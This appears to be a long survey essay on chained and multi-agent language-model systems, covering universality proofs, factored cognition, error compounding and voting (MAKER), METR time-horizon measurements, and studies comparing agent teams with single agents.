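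Each pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, but a series of passes connected by written text can solve every problem in P. If P contains problems outside TC⁰, as is usually conjectured, then the series can solve problems that no single pass can, which directly contradicts the claim that joining limited parts adds nothing. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist for a slightly modified transformer, not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for the required number of passes is probably impractical.

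### A language model inside a universal computer

A model with a fixed context window can receive only a finite number of different inputs. However large that number is, the model is in the same formal class as the shell game, which has a fixed number of states. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that adding external memory to Flan-U-PaLM 540B, an existing Google model, removes this limit without changing the model's weights.

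The memory is a set of labelled entries, one of which holds the next prompt. The scaffold fetches that prompt, inserts the symbol from the current square of the tape and calls the model. The reply contains new values for some entries, including the one for the next prompt. The scaffold saves them and repeats the cycle. Schuurmans kept the scaffold's text processing very simple so that it couldn't do all the computation by itself.

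He then wrote 15 prompt templates, one for each state of a small universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other computer if its tape contains the right program. When this machine is in state A and reads a 0, for example, it must write a 0, move right and switch to state B. There are only two symbols, and one state treats them alike, so only 29 different prompts can occur. Flan-U-PaLM answered all 29 correctly. Schuurmans had removed the randomness from its replies, so those 29 checks covered computations of any length.

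The model needed a lot of help. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable answers to instructions like "if this, do one thing, otherwise do another", so he used only simple if–then instructions. A later paper, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), reports that a language model can simulate a universal computer even without external memory, if its chain of thought can be as long as necessary.

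### Why universality is not enough

Very simple rules are also universal. Rule 110 applies to a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. The next value of a cell depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

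Schuurmans considered using Rule 110 for his proof because Matthew Cook had shown in 2004 that it is universal, at least if the row can start with an endless repeating pattern. Nobody would call its eight entries intelligent, but if a program for AGI exists, Rule 110 could run it, though extremely slowly. Somebody would first have to find the program and encode it in the starting row.

The same is true of Schuurmans's system. You could replace its 540-billion-weight model with a table of 29 prompts and replies, and every computation would come out the same. The computations don't use any information the model contains about chemistry or French. Schuurmans wrote the prompts, and a user would still have to write the program that goes on the tape.

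So universality guarantees that the right program exists but doesn't help anyone find it. There are $2^{1000}$ programs of 1,000 bits, far too many to try one by one. In the case of the fifty reports, any computer could have run a better pipeline. The hard part was realising that the form needed a question about staff numbers.

Meijer compares the model in an agent to a branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which instruction comes next. He notes that an ordinary branch predictor guesses within an existing program, whereas the language model makes up the program one instruction at a time. A chain's general intelligence depends largely on how well the model does this for problems nobody prepared it for. The proofs don't address that question, but they do show that a chain can perform some computations that are too long for a single call.

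### Splitting hard thinking into small pieces

Researchers who study factored cognition want to know how much thinking people or machines could do if each worker did a small part of a hard problem and saw almost nothing of the rest. *Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit research group Ought, defines the approach as breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Ought was interested partly because people can supervise small steps more easily than they can judge the answer to a very hard question.

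The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme version called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person receives a question and has a short time to answer it. She may pass sub-questions to copies of herself, who have the same amount of time and may pass on sub-questions of their own. She sees only their answers. If everyone asks three sub-questions and the process goes ten levels down, it involves 88,573 people, including the first. Christiano proposed HCH as an ideal that developers might approximate by training a model to play the part of the copies.

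Real experiments have been much smaller. Late in 2018, Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, who mostly worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Ought said the experiments were exploratory, meant to improve its methods and not to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

In January 2020 Ought published a report on a more specific task, judging arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, but not the review or the other steps. The groups could detect some bad arguments, because an argument for a false claim often contained an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid.

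Decomposition worked better for machines doing arithmetic. EleutherAI, an open research group, found that GPT-3 did much better at multi-step calculations when the researchers divided them into parts. But arithmetic is close to an ideal case for decomposition, because each step only has to pass a number to the next. And since the researchers chose the parts, the result doesn't show that GPT-3 could have found them itself.

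The main objection to factored cognition is that people can't pass on some kinds of understanding in short messages. If a mathematician who has worked on a problem for a year hands it over to someone with ten minutes and one page of notes, the newcomer may be able to check the next line of a proof, but he won't have her sense of which approaches are promising. Similarly, someone who has never studied a subject can ask for the definition of every term in a hard exercise at the end of a textbook, but learning how the ideas fit together normally takes weeks of practice, which nobody in HCH has time for.

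A defender can reply that enough people passing notes could carry out any computation, including a simulation of the mathematician's brain. This repeats the argument from universality and has the same weakness, because somebody would have to know the simulation's program. If any decomposition counts, the claim that hard thinking can be split up is true but nearly trivial. The interesting claim is that people or models can find useful decompositions of hard problems themselves, and Ought's experiments were too small to test it.

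The objection is somewhat weaker for language models, because a call can pass on 100,000 tokens instead of one page, and every call to the same model starts with the same knowledge in its weights. But on ARC-AGI-3, Astra did much worse when it could carry forward only its notes and not its full reasoning. Even a very capable model loses something when it has to summarise its reasoning.

### Where a chain's ability lies

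When a chain succeeds, the ability could come from the model, from how the designer divided the task, or from the combination. One way to find out is to replace the model and the scaffold one at a time. In Schuurmans's system, a table of 29 entries would work as well as the model, so the ability comes from the prompts and the program on the tape. If an agent's scaffold is only a simple loop, another programmer's loop should work about as well, but a much weaker model should fail.

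The researchers who introduced Tree of Thoughts tried both swaps in the Game of 24. The table shows how many games each combination solved.

| | Single chain of thought | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 4% | 74% |

Changing only the model added one percentage point, changing only the scaffold added 16, and changing both added 71. Most of the improvement therefore came from the combination, so it makes no sense to divide it between model and scaffold.

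The researchers also split the work between the two models. The system solved 64% of the games when GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 rated them, but only 31% when the models switched roles. The stronger model was evidently more useful for proposing good steps than for rating them.

None of these swaps can show that a chain is general, because the game stays the same. The prompts for the tree search were about combining numbers, and someone would have to rewrite them before the system could plan a holiday. Similarly, the hand-written scaffold that let Claude Opus 4.6 master one ARC-AGI-3 game did not help with another. The scaffold that preserved Astra's reasoning, however, contained no strategy for any game, so it helped the model use an ability that the model largely had already.

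A test of generality therefore needs a third change. After the designers have finished the scaffold, someone who had no part in building it should choose new tasks, and nobody should adjust the system for them. If the system still succeeds at a wide range of tasks, it is reasonable to attribute the generality to the system, even though people designed the scaffold. Similarly, we credit a doctor for diagnosing a disease her teachers never mentioned, even though she owes much of her skill to them.

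### Intelligence as a property of a collection

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, thought general intelligence could belong to a collection of systems rather than a single one. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that advanced AI would take the form of services, systems that each do some kind of task, such as translating or designing aircraft. He called the full collection Comprehensive AI Services. He thought people would be inclined to call a coordinated pool of AI resources generally intelligent if it could do physics and medical research, hold conversations about its work, and design spacecraft and new AI systems, even if no single service did all of these.

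A fixed collection of services couldn't help somebody who needed a service it didn't include. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. When a task falls in a gap between tiles, a service that develops new services can gather data and train a system to fill it. The first use takes a lot of time and resources, but later uses don't. Drexler's workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), say that the "C" in the name "does the work of 'G' in AGI".

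This is a good answer to the pipeline objection, because the collection isn't limited to the tasks its designers listed. But a service that could develop any other service sounds like a general intelligence itself, and then the collection would have a general part. Drexler expects narrower services to do this development together, including some that propose designs and others that test or criticise them. That may be possible, but he was describing a future system, so his account can't show that narrow services would be enough.

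He also expected fairly specialised systems to provide the services. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after his report, and a single language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. The parts of today's chains are therefore much more general than he expected.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that are not AGI individually. They argue that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will use many cheaper, specialised agents and software that sends each task to a suitable one. If no single agent can do a task, several can divide it up. They compare the result to a firm and to a market, in which prices coordinate people who each know only a little.

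In their example, agent A has to produce a financial report. Agent B searches for news and company filings, C extracts the figures, D writes code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results. The researchers say the group has an ability that none of its members has. This is true of the system they describe, but the agents may differ only in their tools. If so, one agent with search, a document reader and a place to run code could do the whole job. Meijer finds the term "multi-agent system" a bit pretentious, since nobody calls an ordinary program with many software objects a "multi-object system".

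Tomašev and colleagues propose a standard for recognising a patchwork AGI that is stricter than their example. The network would have to routinely solve tasks that no member could solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as generally intelligent. Applying this fairly would mean giving the best single agent all the tools and the same computing budget, then checking whether the network still did better.

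Tomašev and colleagues think the change could happen gradually, as agents acquire more skills, or suddenly, if someone introduced a better system for dividing tasks among them. The sudden change would involve replacing the scaffold while keeping every model. Results on the game of 24 show that this can greatly improve performance, but they cover only one task, and the improvement requires a sufficiently strong model.

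The patchwork might also include people. Tomašev and colleagues admit that human help could make the idea trivial, because a network with a capable person in it already has a general intelligence. They would still count a network as AGI in a weaker sense if it set its own objectives and used people only for narrow expert jobs or physical work.

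## How errors accumulate in a chain and how they are corrected

Every step added to a chain is another place where it can go wrong. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened at the other steps, and a single wrong step ruins the result. Then the probability that all $n$ steps succeed is

$$P_n = p^n .$$

If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, a chain of 10 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, and a chain of 100 steps about 37%. A chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. To have an even chance of success over 1,000 steps, each step must be correct about 99.93% of the time, or all but one in roughly 1,400 steps.

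Yann LeCun made this argument about single tokens in March 2023, in posts saying that such models "are doomed". *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces the posts. He argued that if each token has probability $e$ of leaving the "tree" of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. He accepted that training can make $e$ smaller, but thought the problem would remain as long as models write one token after another. He said again that they are doomed at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

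The same formula also gives grounds for optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the length $H$ at which a model still succeeds with probability $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} .$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about even odds of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same odds of completing 693. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

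### Independence, difficulty and recovery

The algebra is fine, as Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out, so the dispute is about whether real systems fit the assumptions. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

Errors may cluster in certain runs. Suppose a model makes no mistakes in half of its runs, but in the other half it partly misinterprets its instructions and gets 98% of steps right. Its average accuracy is 99% per step, and it completes 100 steps without an error about 57% of the time, because all the errors fall in the same half of the runs.

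Unequal difficulty has the opposite effect. If 99 steps are certain to succeed and one has a 50% chance, the average accuracy is 99.5%. The formula gives the whole chain a 61% chance of success, but the actual chance is 50%. Counting steps can also be misleading, since adding a thousand more steps that are certain to succeed would not change the result.

The assumption that matters most is that no error is ever repaired. Suppose a chain goes off track with probability $e$ at each step, and once off track gets back with probability $r$ at each step. Over a long run, the probability of being on track settles at

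$$\frac{r}{e+r} .$$

With $e = 1\%$ and $r = 20\%$, this is about 95%, however long the chain is. Reasoning models can recover this way within a single call. LeCun's $e$ should therefore count only the tokens that make a correct final answer impossible, and a false start in a chain of thought usually doesn't do that.

### Models misled by their own mistakes

But GPT-4 sometimes made further mistakes while justifying a wrong answer it had already written. Sinha and colleagues studied this kind of failure with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of 100 common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

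Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to drop below 50%, so accuracy must have fallen along the way.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history contained no errors, which suggests that the length of the text alone was a problem. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect after an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.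 They argue that a model trained to continue text in a likely way will tend to follow a series of mistakes with another.

If one wrong step ruins a task, self-conditioning does no further harm, because the task has already failed. It does the most damage in tasks where errors can be repaired, because it makes repair less likely. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures on three tests of AI agents and judged that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, though they admit such judgements are subjective.

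The reasoning versions of Qwen3 didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them more toward correct answers than likely continuations. The software also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked out each new turn from scratch. Deleting old turns also helped models without reasoning, but only because the latest total contains everything needed for the next step.

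Reasoning also let models do much longer calculations in one reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers from the list with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5 never corrected an error, it got about 99.99% of individual additions right. These models are from 2025, and adding a list of numbers is unusually forgiving because the order doesn't matter.

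### Why three votes help, and when they don't

A scaffold can also reduce errors by making the same call three times and taking the majority answer. The vote is right if at least two of the three calls are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) .$$

At $p = 99\%$, this probability is 99.97%. A chain of 100 steps then succeeds about 97% of the time instead of 37%, using three times as many calls. A chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about 74% of the time.

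Voting works only if the calls make different mistakes. If all three always make the same ones, the 100-step chain succeeds 37% of the time, just as it would with single calls. Suppose half of the errors are shared, so that on one step in 200 every call gives the same wrong answer. The vote corrects nearly all the other errors, but the chain still succeeds only about 60% of the time. Calls to the same model use the same weights and receive the same prompt, so they are likely to share some errors.

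Voting also lowers accuracy when most calls are wrong. If each call is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that majority votes helped only a little, much less than a chain of thought using the same number of tokens.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking success for voting. The task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves to solve. Apple's researchers had seen reasoning models fail on the same puzzle at far smaller sizes.

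The MAKER system used a separate subtask for every move. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. It returned one move and the resulting position. The scaffold repeated the call until one answer had three more votes than any other, then passed the new position to the next step.

If the right answer has only one wrong competitor, it wins a race to a lead of $k$ votes with probability

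$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k} .$$

At an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly what short replies achieved, requiring a lead of three votes gives the wrong answer about once in a billion steps. The chain should then solve the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time, compared with about 35% for a lead of two and practically 0% for single calls. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a puzzle a thousand times longer would need just a slightly larger lead.

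MAKER made every move correctly. It needed at least three model calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The first three rounds of voting accounted for almost all the cost, because few moves needed more. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that the cheap model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. They acknowledge that a short conventional program could print the same moves for almost nothing, but they wanted to test whether language models could carry out a very long procedure.

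Small steps also keep the voting affordable. If each call had to produce $m$ moves, most replies would contain an error, and the expected total cost would rise by a factor of roughly $p^{-(m-1)}$. With an accuracy per move of $p = 0.99$, the total would be 2.7 times as high for calls of 100 moves and about 23,000 times as high for calls of 1,000 moves.

When the researchers tried the model twice on 10,000 random steps, it never failed on the same step both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, especially among very long replies. MAKER therefore discarded replies that exceeded 750 tokens or had the wrong format, on the theory that both are signs of faulty reasoning.

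One step still took 18 votes. In the sample replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, both wrong answers come from reading a stack of disks upside down, and both propose the same illegal move. They describe the resulting position differently, so the scaffold counted them as separate candidates, which split the mistaken votes. The right answer won, but voting can't reliably correct a shared misreading.

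### What the designers of MAKER supplied

Meyerson and colleagues distinguished insight (finding a way to solve a problem) from execution (carrying it out), and tested only execution. They defined the steps, decided what information to pass on and wrote the strategy into every prompt. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk.

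A model could have supplied this strategy, since LLMs suggest it more often than any other. But the experiment did not require the system to find a strategy or notice that it had a bad one. The result shows that a chain of unreliable calls can be extremely reliable, which contradicts the claim that long chains must fail. It adds little evidence of generality, because the designers had reduced the puzzle to a million applications of one rule.

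*LEAD* (2026) describes the same technique on the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle with jumping checkers, and explains that giving each call only the current state keeps earlier errors out of its context. The drawback is that, without the history, the model can't detect that the state it received is the result of a mistake.

In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model itself work out how to break down the problem. Some calls to GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways of splitting up a multiplication, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. However, o1 had already multiplied larger numbers in a single call.

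### Outside checks and self-checks

A reliable checker can succeed where voting fails. Suppose a model finds a correct plan in 20% of attempts. A majority vote among three attempts would be right about 10% of the time. But if a program accepts every correct plan and rejects every wrong one, 20 independent attempts will produce an accepted plan about 99% of the time, since $1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 0.99$.

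In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed planners in which a language model suggests a plan and a separate program with an explicit model of the task checks it. If the plan fails, the program sends criticisms back to the language model, which tries again. Only the checker guarantees that the final plan is correct. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) therefore warns against crediting the language model with planning when it only supplies guesses for something else to test.

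Self-checking offers no such guarantee, because a model that misread a rule once may misread it again. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at every turn, Google's Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

The claim that LLMs can't plan has held up less well than the advice about checkers. Astra completed most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the human baseline, which would be hard without some planning. But the game showed Astra the result of every action, so it wasn't relying only on its own judgement.

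A system writing the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof without corrections would have to make fewer than one error in about 25 million lines to have an even chance of making no mistakes. Claude and Alpöge needed far less accuracy because Lean, a strict checker, rejects invalid steps, and they could try again.

However, a checker covers only what somebody has specified. A program that checked the quotations from the fifty reports would not have noticed the missing question about staff numbers. Many important errors in a chain are ones that nobody has specified a check for. When one agent passes its conclusions to another, the second may also have no independent way to check them.

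### Time horizons

Ordinary work doesn't divide into equal, easily counted steps the way puzzles do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed experts on tasks in software and related fields, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

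OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR also excludes work that someone could easily divide into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that you can understand only if you remember what you have tried. Each call in MAKER gets only the last move and the current position from earlier calls, so completing a million moves in the Tower of Hanoi is little evidence of ability on long tasks of this kind.

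A 50% success rate is low for a step in a chain. Ten linked tasks would all succeed about 0.1% of the time if each had a 50% chance of success, 11% at 80%, and 90% at 99%. So it matters how much shorter a task has to be for an agent to do it reliably.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, offered a simple answer in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each successive minute of human working time. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance,

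$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $t$ is the length of the task and $h$ is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. For o3 it gives:

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 110 minutes |
| 80% | 32% | 35 minutes |
| 90% | 15% | 17 minutes |
| 99% | 1.4% | 1.6 minutes |

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the hazard falls during a task. Hamilton used the curve $S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$, where $\kappa = 1$ means a constant hazard, and found values of $\kappa$ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. At $\kappa = 0.7$, an agent would succeed at tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon 32% of the time instead of 25%. But its 80% horizon would be only a fifth as long as its 50%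 horizon, which is a drawback for anyone who needs reliability.

The curve may instead fall that way because some tasks suit the agent better than others. Suppose half of all tasks suit it well and have a half-life of 1,000 minutes, and the rest have a half-life of 10 minutes. The agent fails about 25% of ten-minute tasks. Yet its success rate hardly drops between 90-minute and 100-minute tasks, because nearly all its successes at those lengths are on tasks that suit it. The overall hazard seems to decline even though it is constant for each kind of task.

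*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can't distinguish these explanations, but that repeated runs of the same task can help. METR's results show that tasks differ a great deal. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

When Zhao reanalysed METR's individual runs, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence that the hazard, meaning the rate of failure among runs that have not yet failed, falls as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard. In the second release, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. A rising hazard could come from compounding errors, or from long tasks being harder for agents than human times suggest. The analysis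 assumes that repeated runs fail independently, and it is a preprint for which AI assistants did much of the mathematics, so it is more useful as a warning about the curves than as a finding about agents.

METR publishes 80% horizons but no 99% horizons, because measuring 99% horizons would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Even the 80% figures depend heavily on the statistical model. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing for differences between tasks of the same length changed the 80% figures by about a factor of ten.

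The tasks are also too easy to measure the newest models reliably. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set. An agent's horizon is easy to estimate when the set contains many tasks shorter and longer than it. When an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the 50% point depends on a few results and on the shape of the curve beyond them. METR had already moved to a larger set in January, when it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026), and in March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. No horizon for Astra seems to have been published.

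## What chained systems have achieved

A chain may do well just because it makes more calls to the model, since models usually do better when they can reason for longer, with or without a chain. To find out what the chaining adds, researchers have to compare the chain with the same model working alone, and they should give the lone model as much computation as the chain uses.

### The doubts of 2023

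In 2023, after Auto-GPT appeared, some people who followed language models closely doubted that systems like it could do better than a good prompt. They accepted that a chain of thought helped. But one sceptic had looked for a natural task that benefited from handing a subproblem to a separate process and passing the answer back, and hadn't found any.

The best counterexample at the time was Voyager, a language-model agent that played Minecraft. Its scaffold described the state of the game in text, and the model wrote programs to act in the game. Voyager played much better than Auto-GPT, and its developers removed parts of the scaffold to show that several of them mattered. Some of its skill also came from the very detailed prompts its developers had written.

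The sceptics' opponents were fairly cautious. One gave a 50% chance that splitting a problem among calls that can't see one another's context would help about as much as a chain of thought does. Another expected people to build clumsy scaffolds that did a job passably before anyone trained a model to do it, and thought the gap might mostly close as models improved.

### Anthropic's research system

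In June 2025 Anthropic reported a large gain from using several models together to search the web and answer open-ended questions. A system in which Claude Opus 4 directed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's internal test. That figure is presumably relative (a rise from 40% to 76%, for example), but Anthropic didn't give the underlying scores.

One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the work among the worker agents, which found the right names. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. The programmer Simon Willison had been sceptical of running several prompts when one careful prompt usually produced something useful, but he wrote in *Anthropic* (2025), a note on his blog, that the company's account had changed his mind.

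The team was also expensive. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic thinks teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

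The team's gain came from a different test, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that extra tokens produced 80% of that gain. It still suggests that a single agent with four times as many tokens would have closed part of the gap. But a single agent may fill its context window before it can use that many tokens well, while each worker starts with an empty one.

Anthropic's engineers also supplied much of the research method. In their prompts, they told the lead agent to use one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, and more than ten workers for complex research. Human testers noticed that early versions tended to choose web pages written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers, so the engineers added guidance on choosing sources. The lead agent still had to divide up each new question itself. Anthropic says such teams are a poor fit for most programming, where the parts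 of a task depend more on one another.

### One agent with the same budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, gave single agents and teams of agents the same number of reasoning tokens. The questions required linking several facts, and the models came from three families: Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and versions of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The results suggest that many of the reported advantages of teams come from extra computation and the way models handle long contexts rather than from teamwork.

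They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose $Y$ is the right answer, $X$ is the full text that one agent reads, and $M$ is the message it writes for another agent. Then

$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;X),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality, and it means that a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. An agent that has the whole text therefore starts with at least as much information as one that has only the message.

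The argument depends on the single agent making perfect use of its context. Real models get less reliable as their prompts get longer, so Tran and Kiela predict that teams will become competitive when a single agent handles its context badly, or when the team can use more computation. The inequality also doesn't account for the work of reaching an answer. A large number contains all the information about its prime factors, but finding them still takes computation. So a message that reports a worker's finished calculation can be more useful than the raw material, even though it contains less information.

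### Which tasks gain and which lose

The largest comparison covers a wider range of work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of task, model and arrangement, using the same prompts and tools throughout. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of team:

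- independent agents, whose outputs the system joined together without comparing them
- workers under a lead
- agents that debated with one another
- a hybrid with a lead and some direct discussion between workers

The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's average score.

| Type of task | Single agent | Highest reported change with a team | Lowest reported change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
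| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the tests and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

Financial analysis gained the most because the work divides naturally. One agent could read the news while a second searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. Planning in Minecraft doesn't divide this way. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and made the wall. A team left the crafting to one agent and used up the budget on two others that didn't help, one researching the recipe and one checking an inventory that everyone could already see.

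The results for independent agents are the least informative, because Kim and colleagues deliberately left out voting and any comparison of answers to isolate the effect of working in parallel. A competent designer would normally include one or the other. Measured by failed tasks, these agents increased errors only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The paper's much higher figure of 17.2 for how much they "amplify" errors is an estimate of extra work based on records of the runs.

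Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible because there is less room for improvement, while coordination still adds overhead. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test in software repair and command-line work. But on the office tasks, a debating team did slightly better than a single agent, even though the single agent scored 62.9%.

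The statistical evidence for the rule is weaker than the paper suggests. The rule depends on an interaction between the number of agents and the single agent's score, which was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for having only six sets of tasks. The finding that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do well remained significant, but it doesn't imply a threshold.

The budgets may not have been equal either. The paper says every arrangement had the same total of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. But it also reports that the hybrid had a fifth as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the single agent. Since the two succeeded about equally often, the hybrid must have used nearly five times as many tokens. If the teams used more tokens, their losses in Minecraft look even worse, and the extra computation may explain part of their gain in financial analysis.

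Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to their data, and it picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for guessing. The formula could help someone choose a scaffold for a similar task. But the held-out configurations came from the same six tests, and the formula predicted success rates poorly on a test left out of the fitting.

### How teams fail

Mert Cemri and colleagues had already examined what goes wrong inside such teams. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) they collected more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven popular systems, and noted that teams often gained very little on standard tests. They developed their classification from a close reading of 150 records. It has 14 kinds of failure in three classes, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises:

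| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent departs from its task or role; nothing tells the system when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | A conversation starts over; an agent wanders off the task or ignores what another told it |
| Verification | Nobody checks a result, or the check is wrong |

Some of these failures, such as wandering off task or stopping too early, can also happen with a single agent. But a team adds new ways to fail, such as one agent ignoring another's message, as well as new chances to catch mistakes.

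*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which agents had to estimate a probability. In one, the agents criticised one another's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. More reviewers might not have helped, because the reviewing caused the failure. In the other, agents in the later steps of a pipeline settled on a confident probability without checking that the evidence from earlier steps had any substance.

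Other problems appear when the agents don't share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that keep their own private information. Such a team may never discover that one of its members can do what it needs, and failing to ask for clarification becomes a more serious problem. Some of the failures in the earlier list, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't arise there. These findings matter for the idea that AGI could first appear as a patchwork of specialised agents, because a network that has every necessary skill can still fail if the agent with the task can't find the agent with the right skill.

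### Texts too long for one call

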